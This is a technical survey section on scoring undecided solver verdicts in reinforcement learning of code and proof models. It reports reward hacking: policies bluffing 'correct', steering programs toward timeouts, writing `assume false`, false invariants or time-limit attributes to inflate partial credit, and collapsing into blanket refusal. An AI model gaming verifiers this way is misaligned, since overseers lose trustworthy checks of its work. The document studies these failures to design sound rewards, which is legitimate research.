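None of the SMT-based systems described so far has varied u. The closest controlled test is in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026). In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function should fail, earning r if a checker confirms the failure. It can also answer "correct", which always earns b because no test can confirm it. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b and never leads to a confirmed answer, so p′ = 0, q′ = 1 and q = 0. With r = 1, the threshold is then p, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work.

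They also used small logic puzzles written in Datalog, a language of facts and rules, and grade-school mathematics with "I don't know" as the unchecked answer. Some of the Datalog models were first given extra training that rewarded only confirmed answers, which raised p. The table gives the reward for the unchecked answer as a multiple of the predicted threshold. A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the cases that called for it, and collapsed if it did so in at most 20%.

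| Task and starting model | p | Highest payoff at which all runs survived | Lowest payoff at which all runs collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.67 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | 0.93 | none found |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
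| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Mathematics, "I don't know" | 0.70 | 1.06 | 1.28 |

No run with a payoff below the threshold collapsed. Most entries are based on only one or two runs, and the brackets for code are wide, but a formula with no fitted constants predicted the outcome fairly well.

Some runs slightly above the threshold recovered because p rises during training. At 5% above it, the share of honest answers in all four runs on the two-level puzzles first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's certificates improved. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improving, and all four runs collapsed. A policy that learns to write provable programs raises its threshold in the same way, if it learns before steering crowds out its honest attempts.

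Bluffing takes one word, whereas a policy has to discover which constructions make a solver time out or return "unknown". The experiment therefore supports the comparison of rewards, but it can't show how quickly a policy would start steering toward those constructions.

### From hard tasks to easy ones

Each task has its own threshold, but the policy uses the same parameters for all tasks. A behavior that raises reward on hard tasks can therefore spread to tasks where it lowers reward.

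*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with explicit refusals. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on some questions it usually got right and some it usually got wrong. The model used its first token to either answer or refuse. A refusal earned 0, a correct answer earned +1, and a wrong answer earned a penalty large enough that answering every question gave a negative average reward. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 on 500 of the questions the model usually got right. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

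The model collapsed into refusing in all three runs. In paired control runs, Che and colleagues switched off the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The model kept answering the easy questions, so the pressure to refuse had come entirely from the hard ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

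Two common safeguards failed during the collapse into refusal. Average reward gave no warning, as it rises when refusals replace wrong answers, which score lower. The KL term did not prevent the collapse because its effect weakens as refusal becomes near-certain, at the same rate as the reward signal.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a milder form of the same spillover. Training on correct programs, where "correct" is the right verdict, made the model call buggy programs correct too. At a payoff 20% below the threshold, one code model identified only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 92% when the training set held only buggy programs. A solver-based policy could show the same dip if some tasks reward a hard-to-check style for good reasons and others don't.

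### What group normalization does to a small score

The threshold is based on average rewards, but GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group. In the example group of eight answers, u = 0.5 gives a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.39, so the advantages are +1.44 for a proof, +0.16 for an undecided answer and −1.12 for a rejection. An undecided answer has a positive advantage whenever u exceeds the pass rate among the decided answers, which is 2/5 here. Setting u to 0.5 therefore reinforces answers 7 and 8, which are wrong, while 0.3 would make them less probable.

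In a group without a proof, the size of u no longer matters. Suppose the solver rejects five answers and reaches no verdict on three. The mean is 3u/8 and the standard deviation is √15·u/8, so each undecided answer has the advantage

$$\frac{u - 3u/8}{\sqrt{15}\,u/8} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 1.29$$

The score cancels, as the size of a penalty does, so 0.001 gives the same result as 0.9.

These groups are common on hard tasks. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, 39% of groups of eight contain no proof but a mixture of rejected and undecided answers. Averaged over all possible groups, an undecided answer has an advantage of about +1.3 even when u is barely above zero. On the easier task, with p = 0.30, the average is about −0.4, because most groups contain a proof, which lowers the advantage of the undecided answers. Normalization has in effect lowered the threshold on the hard task from 0.035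 to zero.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in models that may answer "I don't know" and calls it the "abstention trap". In groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever they are rewarded more than wrong answers. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that shape abstention. *TruthRL* reports that abstention rises over training in groups that have no correct answer and falls in groups that have one.

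Gao and colleagues compared two rewards on factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. One gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The other gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else.

| Model and reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
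| Llama-3.1-8B, 1/0/0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, +1/0/−1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1/0/0 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

With a small batch size of 64, the +1/0/−1 reward led the model to abstain 100% of the time, and it stopped learning. On factual questions, reducing wrong answers can be worth losing some correct ones. A program that times out doesn't offer this benefit, because nobody can tell from the timeout that the model was unsure.

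Their remedy would also backfire here. It rewards abstaining with +1 if no answer in the group is correct and with −1 if at least one is. Applied to timeouts, it would reward steering toward them in exactly the groups where honest work gets no reward. Their first training stage does carry over. It uses the 1/0/0 reward on half of the data, so that groups without a correct answer have no effect. For a solver, this corresponds to setting u = 0.

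Normalization also makes steering hard to undo. If a policy steers so often that a group contains seven undecided answers and one decided answer, the decided answer gets +2.65 if the solver proves it and −2.65 if the solver rejects it. These values are the same for any u between 0 and 1, so u = 0.01 has the same effect as u = 0.5. Decided answers then gain on average only if the solver proves more than half of them. On the hard task above, the solver proves 5 of every 90 honest answers it decides, so training would push the policy back toward steering.

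Che and colleagues prove the corresponding result for refusals. With their penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only if its chance of being right exceeds 82%. When answers are rare, group normalization reduces the effective penalty to 1, and the cutoff falls to 50%. They also prove that discarding uniform groups and sampling new ones, as in DAPO, does not change the expected push per sampled answer.

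On easy tasks the effect is reversed. If the solver proves five answers and reaches no verdict on three, each undecided answer has an advantage of −1.29 for any u below 1, so even a generous score doesn't make steering attractive. This may explain a result from Bottman and Oblomkov, who did not divide by the standard deviation in their runs. They calculate that doing so would have raised the tolerable reward for bluffing on their two-level puzzles from 0.77 to about 1.

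The simplest way to keep small scores small is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. An undecided answer in the group without a proof then has an advantage of 5u/8, or 0.0125 for u = 0.02. The push toward steering remains, but in proportion to the score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and reliable.

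The score u for undecided answers can also be computed from the group. If u equals the pass rate among the decided answers, undecided answers always have an advantage of zero, which is close to leaving them out of training. In a group without a proof, u is 0 and the whole group has no effect.

### Leaving undecided answers out

To leave undecided answers out of training, the code drops them before it computes the mean and standard deviation. The example group then has two proofs and three rejections, with a mean reward of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

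| Answers | Outcome | u = 0.5 | u = 0.4 (decided pass rate) | Undecided answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | proved | +1.44 | +1.55 | +1.22 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | rejected | −1.12 | −1.03 | −0.82 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | no verdict | +0.16 | 0 | – |

Answer 6, which is correct, no longer counts against the policy, and answers 7 and 8 no longer receive any reward. Leaving out the undecided answers still gives training a distinct objective, as a short derivation shows, even though omission seems to assume the least about them.

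Let p be the probability that the solver proves an answer, d = 1 − q the probability that it reaches a verdict, and s = p/d the pass rate among decided answers. Training moves the parameters along ∇log π(y), the direction that makes answer y more probable, multiplied by the answer's advantage. Two standard identities help. The average of ∇log π(y), counting only proved answers, is ∇p, and counting only decided answers it is ∇d. In a large group, the mean reward of the decided answers is close to s, so before the division by σ the average update is

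$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{decided}}\,(r - s)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \nabla p - s\,\nabla d = d\,\nabla\!\left(\frac{p}{d}\right) = d\,\nabla s$$

Ignoring the limits on each update and the KL term, the update on each task points in the direction that raises s, because d and σ are positive. Dividing by σ only changes each task's weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that ordinary GRPO with large groups optimizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. With omission, s replaces p.

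Training thus maximizes p if missing verdicts are scored as failures, p + q if they are scored as passes, and p/(1 − q) if they are left out. If missing verdicts don't depend on the answer, as when a server crashes, the policy can't change q, and leaving them out only loses some data. It is therefore right to leave out failures that the harness can trace to the machine.

A policy that controls how often the solver reaches a verdict can raise its pass rate without producing more answers that the solver can prove. Suppose that of 100 answers the solver proves 10, rejects 80 and reaches no verdict on 10. The pass rate among decided answers is 10/90, or 11%. If the policy makes 60 of the rejected answers too hard for the solver to decide, the rate rises to 10/30, or 33%, with the same 10 proofs.

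Training does not directly reinforce omitted answers, because they have no advantage, but it can make them more likely by penalizing rejected ones. When the solver rejects a wrong program, training lowers the probability of every choice that led to it, including the choice to write the invariant in a form the solver could check. The alternatives to that form become more probable, and some of them are hard to check. When the solver proves a program, the easily checked form becomes more probable. If the policy can partly tell whether its code is right by the time it writes the invariant, it can learn to use the easily checked form for correct code and a harder one for wrong code.

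A habit that removes verdicts equally from correct and wrong answers leaves s unchanged, so omission doesn't reinforce it. This is an advantage over a fixed score, which rewards such a habit whenever u exceeds the success rate. The steering in the first example of this section doesn't remove verdicts equally. Of its decided answers, 0.02/0.05 = 40% are proofs, compared with 33% for honest work on the easier task and 6% on the harder one, so omission would reinforce steering on both tasks. The reinforcement would be weak at first, because the solver decides only one in twenty of the steering answers and the rest have no effect.

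Omitting undecided answers also leaves less data to train on as the solver decides fewer of them. If it decides only 10% of answers, 81% of groups of eight contain fewer than two decided answers, and those groups provide no training signal. The pass rate among decided answers can stay high even then, so a team that uses omission also needs to track the share of answers the solver decides.

A coding mistake can easily produce a different rule. If the harness scores undecided answers as 0, computes the mean over all eight answers, and only then removes the undecided ones from the update, the decided answers keep the advantages they have with u = 0. Those advantages no longer sum to zero, and they favor decided answers as a group. This weakens the incentive to turn failures into answers the solver can't decide, but doesn't eliminate it.

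*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) trains an agent to choose proof steps in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. If a step exceeds the time limit, the system retries it with a longer limit. A step that then succeeds carries a fixed penalty, and a step that times out again becomes permanently unavailable, so the agent can't gain by choosing it. This removes an option rather than a training sample. A policy that writes whole programs has no short list of options from which to remove the slow ones.

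### JURY-RL's four fallback rewards

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards for inconclusive checks while keeping the rest of the training the same. It uses Lean for the checks and trains on 7,500 mathematics problems without using their answer key.

The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. One model translates the problem and the candidate into a Lean statement, a second checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with the candidate answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. If not, the check is inconclusive and all eight solutions get a fallback reward. Chen and colleagues tested four fallbacks:

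- zero for every solution;
- a reward for the majority answer, although Lean has not confirmed it;
- a reward for a randomly chosen answer;
- ResZero, their own proposal, which turns against the majority and ranks the remaining answers by their support.

With zero for every solution, all advantages are zero, so this fallback amounts to leaving the whole group out of training. ResZero assigns

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha + \gamma & \text{if solution } i \text{ gives the majority answer} \\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma = c\,\alpha^2$$

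α is the share of solutions with the majority answer. For a minority solution, $z_i$ is the share of the other minority solutions that agree with it, and $\bar z$ is the average of these shares. The constant c sets the penalty for the majority and was 0.01 in the experiments. The term γ makes the eight rewards sum to zero.

Suppose four solutions answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20, and Lean can't prove that 12 is right. Then α = 0.5, and $z_i$ is 2/3 for the solutions that answer 15 and 0 for the one that answers 20. The rewards are −0.0025 for each 12, +0.086 for each 15 and −0.248 for the 20. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are about −0.02 for each 12, +0.84 for each 15 and −2.42 for the 20, so training has little direct effect on the majority answer, reinforces the second most common one and strongly discourages the least common one.

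If all minority solutions agree, or there is only one, the group has just two reward values and c cancels out, as a small u does. When seven solutions agree and one differs, the one that differs gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as the only proof in a group would get, even though nothing has verified its answer.

The next table gives the average score over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

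| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Lean, then majority answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Lean, then random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Lean, then zero | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, then ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote alone, no Lean | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Correct answers from the answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

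ResZero has the highest average of the four fallbacks on every model, and it roughly matches training on the answer key. It leads the zero fallback by 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the three models. The gap is wider when the models get several attempts at each problem. On five mathematics benchmarks, the smallest model solved 59.4% of problems in at least one attempt with ResZero and 48.0% with the zero fallback, while the largest solved 64.0% and 61.4%.

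Rewarding the unconfirmed majority answer made both Qwen models much worse, but only on harder problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, but still scored 90.5% on grade-school mathematics. Chen and colleagues explain that the reward reinforces a false consensus, which is most likely on problems the policy usually gets wrong.

That row casts doubt on the precision of the whole table. Under the published formulas, a solution with the majority answer earns 1 whether or not Lean confirms it. This is the same reward as majority voting without Lean, yet the averages differ by 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points. Either the implementation differed in a way the formulas don't show, or two runs with the same reward can end 7 points apart. In the second case, ResZero's lead of one or two points over zero is weak evidence, although it appears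 on all three models.

An inconclusive check also means something different here because Lean never rejects a candidate. Wrong answers count as inconclusive, along with correct ones that the pipeline fails to prove. In the run with the largest model, 47% of checks were inconclusive at the start and 29% at the end. Chen and colleagues report that the pipeline confirms 88% of correct candidates and that the majority answer was correct in 50.9% of groups at the start and 67.9% at the end. If the 88% held throughout, the candidate was correct in about 13% of inconclusive groups at first and 28% later. ResZero pushes the policy away from these correct answers, and does so more often as the policy improves.

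Failures often occur in translation, before any search for a proof. The first model produced a valid Lean statement for 95% of problems from one standard test set but for only 67% of those from AIME 2025. The policy has little influence on this step because it writes ordinary mathematics, which other models translate into Lean. To influence the outcome, it would need to give a final answer that is hard to formalize or prove and that also wins the vote. A policy that writes Dafny has more influence because it writes most of the solver query itself.

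The design also checks only one candidate per group, so all eight solutions share the same outcome. An SMT-based group can contain a mix of proved, rejected and undecided programs, and comparing them creates the incentive to steer. ResZero doesn't transfer directly to that setting because it needs solutions that agree on a final answer, and two programs for the same task rarely match.

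## Answers with many proof obligations and partial credit

Each answer in the example group has a single outcome, but a verifier may send the solver dozens of queries for one program, and their results can differ. The reward code has to combine these results into one number, and how it combines them can reward a timeout even when the designer meant to treat timeouts as failures.

### Three ways to combine the verdicts

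Suppose a program has N obligations. The solver proves P of them, the verifier reports F as failed, and U end without a verdict, so N = P + F + U. The reward code can then use

- all or nothing, which gives 1 if P = N and 0 otherwise;
- the fraction proved, P/N;
- one minus the fraction reported as failed, 1 − F/N, which equals (P + U)/N.

Partial credit can be the fraction of obligations proved, or one minus the fraction that failed. The two are equal when the solver decides every obligation. An undecided obligation earns no credit under the first method and full credit under the second, so choosing between them amounts to setting u = 0 or u = 1 for each obligation instead of for the whole answer.

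If a program has ten obligations and the solver proves eight and times out on two, the program scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring, 0.8 if the reward is the fraction proved, and 1.0 if the reward is one minus the fraction rejected. If the solver rejects the two obligations instead, the scores are 0, 0.8 and 0.8. Subtracting only rejections therefore rewards a timeout more than a rejection and gives an unfinished proof the same score as a complete one.

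All-or-nothing scoring avoids this but penalizes long programs. If the solver proves each true obligation 98% of the time, independently of the others, a correct program with ten obligations passes 82% of the time and one with fifty only 36%.

### A limit per query or for the whole program

Suppose eight of the ten obligations take one second each and the other two would run for hours. The solver works through them in order. The table compares a limit of 10 seconds per query with a limit of 30 seconds for the whole program.

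| Limit | Proved | No verdict | All or nothing | Fraction proved | One minus fraction failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s per query | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 s in total, hard obligations last | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 s in total, hard obligations first | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Either limit, all ten in one query | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If a time limit applies to the whole program, the fraction of obligations proved depends on their order, so a policy could raise its score by putting the easy methods first. A time limit on each query removes this effect, but the total time then grows with the number of queries, and a policy that adds fifty hard assertions could occupy a processor for more than eight minutes. A harness can set both limits and count every obligation it never reached as undecided.

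The last row is close to Dafny's default of one query per method. According to Darum's documentation, the option `--isolate-assertions` gives each assertion its own batch, and Dafny can then report resource use for each one. Partial credit for proofs needs this splitting, because a timeout on a combined query doesn't show which obligations the solver could have proved separately.

### When a missing report looks like success

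Errors are easy to count because verifiers print them, but a score based on that count is 1 whenever the error list is empty (F = 0), even if nothing was proved. The list is empty when the verifier proves everything, but it can also be empty because the harness stopped the verifier before it printed anything, the verifier ran out of memory, or the program didn't compile and no obligation reached the solver.

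A partial list of errors is harder to notice. If a program has six false obligations and the run stops after reporting one, the program scores 0.9 instead of 0.4. The policy scores higher if it makes the verifier stop early, for instance by placing a slow lemma before the method it can't prove. Shortening the list for display also inflates the score if the reward code counts errors from the shortened list.

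The safer design starts every obligation at zero and adds credit only when the verifier explicitly reports a proof, so a lost report lowers the score. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing reward verifiers before training, which means feeding them many unusual inputs to find wrong answers they accept. In its controlled tests, search and simple learning methods exploited realistic verifier bugs to get high rewards for incorrect outputs in mathematics, structured tool calls and code verification. For a reward based on proof obligations, the inputs should include programs that crash the verifier, exceed its limit or produce a cut-off report.

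### The Berkeley and AWS reward

Ma and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and AWS, built the most detailed partial-credit reward among the SMT-based systems, covering Dafny and the Python verifier Nagini. The policy works as an agent for up to 20 turns. In each turn it can call the verifier, run the program, check its own work for forbidden changes, or submit. The episode keeps its best submission.

They train on two tasks. In *code generation*, the policy receives a specification and writes the code with its proof annotations, such as loop invariants. In *annotation repair*, it receives the specification and correct code, and writes only the annotations. The programs come from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and SWE-Proof, which pairs real changes to Python projects with Nagini models of the required behaviour.

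The reward sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. For category c, let $N_c$ be the number of obligations the task starts with and $e_c$ the number of failures the verifier reports on the submitted program. The *obligation ratio* is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{e_c}{N_c}\right), \qquad W = \sum_{c \in C} w_c$$

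Here C is the set of categories in which the task has at least one obligation, and the weight $w_c$ sets how much category c counts.

In code generation, postconditions get a weight of 1, preconditions and safety get 0.5, and invariants and termination get 0.25. In annotation repair, where the main task is to supply missing invariants, invariants get 1, postconditions get 0.5, and the rest get 0.25.

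Ma and colleagues compute $N_c$ before the episode begins. They verify the program they give the policy, checking each obligation in isolation, and count the obligations that remain unproved. Without a fixed denominator, a policy could raise the fraction proved by adding trivially true assertions to its program. If it had proved eight of ten obligations, adding 90 such assertions would raise the fraction from 0.8 to 0.98.

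For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also add probes, which are annotations taken from a reference proof and hidden from the policy. The harness inserts each probe into the submitted program as a separate assertion and tests whether the policy's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. The assertions have to be separate because the verifier may assume a loop invariant while checking that the loop preserves it, so a probe inserted as an invariant would help to prove itself. When Ma and colleagues tested programs with meaningless annotations, most of the probes passed as invariants, but only about a third as many passed as separate assertions.

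The full score of a submission is

$$s = \Omega - 1.0\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{audit failed}] - 3.0\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{proof check failed}] + 2.0\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{verified and proof intact}]$$

The integrity audit has two parts. One compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause. The other is the proof check, which looks for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof. Such constructs are easy to use, since Debian's manual page for Dafny lists a default setting that allows `assume` statements. A submission that fails either part counts as rejected, so it gets no bonus even if the verifier accepts it. The scores fall into this order:

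| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Verified only with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted in the whole episode | −1.5 |
| Proof check failed | −2 or less |

In one episode, the task required a number whose square lies strictly between two bounds, and for some bounds no such number exists. The policy wrote `assume false`, and Dafny then reported success. The submission had Ω = 1 and failed both parts of the audit, so it scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

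The −1.5 penalty for never submitting counters the tendency of other penalties to discourage submission. Early in training most submissions score near zero, so a model loses little reward by not submitting. Without this term, the share of episodes with no submission rose during the first twenty training steps. Repeating an identical submission or producing a turn without a valid action subtracts 0.25, up to a cap.

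### What a timed-out run scores

Each verifier call has a limit on elapsed time for the whole program, 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, which is slower to start. Ma and colleagues treat a timeout as a failure to verify, so the submission doesn't get the bonus of 2. But the score also includes Ω, and they don't give the value of $e_c$ for a timeout in the main text or the appendices.

Ma and colleagues describe Ω as the fraction of obligations discharged, but their formula subtracts reported failures. If a timed-out run reports no failures and the code has no special rule for it, Ω is 1, the most an unverified program can earn. A footnote sets Ω to 0 for programs that don't compile, because they report no failures and would otherwise get 1, but it doesn't cover timeouts. If the code also sets Ω to 0 for a timeout, the timed-out program earns the same as one that doesn't compile.

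The nine episodes printed in the appendix show no timeouts, but they do show how the code scores failures it doesn't count. Several programs that the verifier rejected have an obligation ratio of 1.0. In one, the only reported error was in an assertion that the policy had added. In another, Dafny reported a syntax error, "invalid SetDisplayExpr", and the ratio was still 1.0 despite the rule for programs that don't compile. A Nagini program with an unsupported construct got 0. The code evidently does not always detect that a run stopped before any proof, so it may also miss timeouts.

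Their check against the verifier's summary line ensures that a program counted as verified really was. This protects the bonus but not the partial credit below it.

The effect of a wrong Ω depends on the rest of the group. Suppose seven of eight episodes end with an accurate score of 0.6 and one times out with a score of 1.0. The timed-out episode gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone proof would get. If one of the seven verifies instead and scores 3, its advantage is +2.61, while the timed-out episode gets +0.06 and the other six get −0.45. The verification bonus nearly removes the incentive to time out, but only in groups that contain a proof.

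A policy might also be able to cause timeouts easily. Besides the resource-limit attribute mentioned earlier, Dafny's reference manual lists `{:timeLimit N}`, which sets a time limit, and `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off. The audit rejects directives that exclude code from verification, but its description doesn't mention attributes that only shorten the time allowed. The description also doesn't cover whether the comparison of specifications would catch one.

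### Comparison with a binary reward

To test partial credit, Ma and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with a binary reward of 1 for a soundly verified program and 0 for anything else. They kept the environment, the other settings and the number of training steps unchanged. The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that each model solved in one attempt.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
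|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial-credit reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In code generation, the held-out set has 124 programs, so the difference between 93.5% and 71.0% is 28 programs. In annotation repair, the difference is only two out of 129. Each run's rate comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out set, which inflates the rates somewhat. The comparison also has only one result per reward. Neither limitation is likely to explain a gap of 28 programs.

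Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where a binary reward gives no signal. That is plausible, but the untrained model solved about two thirds of the tasks in both settings, so the same advantage should have appeared in annotation repair. It may not have appeared there because most DafnyBench repair tasks have no hidden probes left after the harness removes those that need no proof work, so Ω has fewer steps to distinguish partial proofs. The binary reward also gives 0 to both cheating and honest failures, so the two rewards differ in their penalties as well as in partial credit.

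During code generation, a second model, trained on annotation repair and then frozen, also rewrites each submission's annotations, and the episode's score is the higher of the two results. Without this repair model, the partial-credit run still reached 88.7%, well above the binary run, which had its own repair model.

The reward also worked on SWE-Proof, where code generation rose from 56.3% to 100% and annotation repair from 3.1% to 68.8%. The repair result is good evidence that training can start when almost nothing verifies, though Ma and colleagues report no repair run with a binary reward. Models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gained 8 to 13 points on DafnyBench code generation, but none solved more than 3.4% of SWE-Proof repair tasks. On three test suites outside both training sets, the 35-billion-parameter model gained between 3.6 and 24.5 points. When the agent also had to fix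 the real Python project, the share of issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% with the specialist's help, but the trend without that help was indistinguishable from zero.

The shorter Lean limit discussed earlier made training faster, but Ma and colleagues found that lowering the verifier's time limit did not shorten a training step, because verifier calls overlap with text generation. They don't report how often calls timed out, and they didn't vary how timeouts were scored, so the comparison supports partial credit as a whole but not any particular rule for scoring missing verdicts.

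### What partial credit still rewards

Partial credit can reward a policy for proving easy obligations and leaving hard ones unproved. Suppose the ten obligations are eight safety checks and two postconditions, and the policy proves only the safety checks. Scoring by the fraction of obligations proved gives 0.8. Averaging the two categories equally gives 0.5, and the weights for code generation give 0.33. Ma and colleagues chose unequal weights because, with equal weights, a program that compiled but had nothing proved about its result scored about as well as one whose postcondition was proved for a simple case.

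If the policy also proves one of the two postconditions, the ratio is 0.67. Suppose it can do that reliably, or else try a complete proof that succeeds with probability x and otherwise times out with Ω = 0. The complete proof has the higher expected reward if

- x > 0, with a binary reward;
- x > 0.67, with the obligation ratio alone;
- x > 0.22, with the ratio and the bonus of 2.

The bonus therefore removes most of the incentive that partial credit creates to skip hard proofs, but a policy that rarely completes them still earns more by submitting only the easy part. If timeouts leave Ω at 1, the complete attempt earns at least 1 and is always worth making, even when x = 0. In the actual system, a policy can also submit the partial proof first and then attempt the rest, since only the best submission counts.

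Keeping the best submission raises the expected reward for unreliable proofs. A proof that finishes within the limit half of the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs. The harness reuses its earlier result for an identical program, so resubmitting the same program does not start a new run, but changing a comment presumably would.

The fixed denominator stops a policy from earning credit with a trivially true invariant. A false invariant can still help, because Dafny assumes the invariant when it checks the code after the loop. In code generation, $N_c$ comes from the specification alone, so failures of the policy's own loop invariants don't normally count. In one printed episode, for example, the task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The policy first submitted an algorithm that works only on sorted arrays, with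 invariants that Dafny could not prove. Every counted obligation passed, so the ratio was 1.0. Two turns later, the policy submitted a correct algorithm without invariants and got 0.67. The specialist then added the missing annotations, and the program verified.

Without the specialist, the reward would have ranked the wrong algorithm above the correct one. A loop with `invariant false` would probably get the same credit, since everything after the loop can be proved by assuming `false`. The audit accepted the unproved invariants in the episode because the verifier checks them and reports their failure. Counting those failures against the policy would prevent this, but would also penalize honest attempts to find an invariant.

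An extra assertion can remove a failure from the count in the same way. In one repair episode, Dafny could not prove the postcondition and the ratio was 0.67. The policy then stated the missing fact in an assertion just before the end. Dafny could not prove the assertion but assumed it afterwards, so the postcondition passed and the ratio rose to 1.0. Here the credit was useful, because the policy found the missing step on its next turn. In another run on the same task, the policy reached 1.0 on its second turn and then spent nineteen more turns on variations without finishing the proof. Once Ω is 1, partial credit is the same for a program that needs one more line and one whose proof rests on a false claim.

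The flaws in the partial score did not dominate the training runs. The reward and the share of held-out programs that verified rose together, and the share of submissions that failed the audit fell from between 10% and 45% at the start to nearly zero for the largest model on DafnyBench. Comparing the reward with held-out results is necessary because, as Tan notes about the staged Dafny reward, a rising curve can reflect improvement at the verifier's scoring rather than at the tasks. The flaws would matter more on harder tasks, where fewer groups contain a complete proof.

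## Settling no-verdict cases before they are scored

The choice of u matters less when fewer answers need it. Before computing any reward, a harness can try to settle undecided answers with a longer time limit, another solver, tests or a proof assistant. Barring bugs, extra proof attempts can't make a wrong program pass, as long as each one tries to prove the original obligations. But they take time, and some answers will remain undecided, so the designer still needs a rule for scoring them.

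### Step limits and second attempts

Limiting the solver by steps instead of seconds removes the timeouts caused by a busy machine, with almost no overhead, though it doesn't settle any queries. Milikic and colleagues used both kinds of limit when they collected Lean verdicts, with 800,000 "heartbeats" (Lean's unit of work) and 180 seconds per command.

The timeouts that remain under a step limit depend on the answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, a policy can adapt its outputs to errors that follow a pattern but not to random ones. A step limit therefore makes the reward fairer but also makes any trick for avoiding a verdict more reliable. The harness must also prevent the policy from changing the limit, because Lean programs can set their own with the `maxHeartbeats` option, which is not among the six constructs that Milikic and colleagues' pre-check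 forbids.

A second attempt with a larger limit can settle real timeouts, but the share it settles depends on the tool. Raising the limit tenfold settled 92% of the Lean timeouts described earlier. SMT solvers gained far less in *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026). In that system, a language model proposes certificates, which are formulas that prove a physical system such as a robot stable or safe, and SMT solvers check the resulting obligations. On a fixed set of 81 certificates, the solvers verified 58 within 30 seconds per obligation and only 59 within 900 seconds. These obligations differ from Dafny's queries because they concern real-valued functions rather than mostly quantifiers, but Zhou and colleagues also found that more time barely reduced instability. For an unstable query, a new random seed may help more than a longer limit, because it changes the path the search takes.

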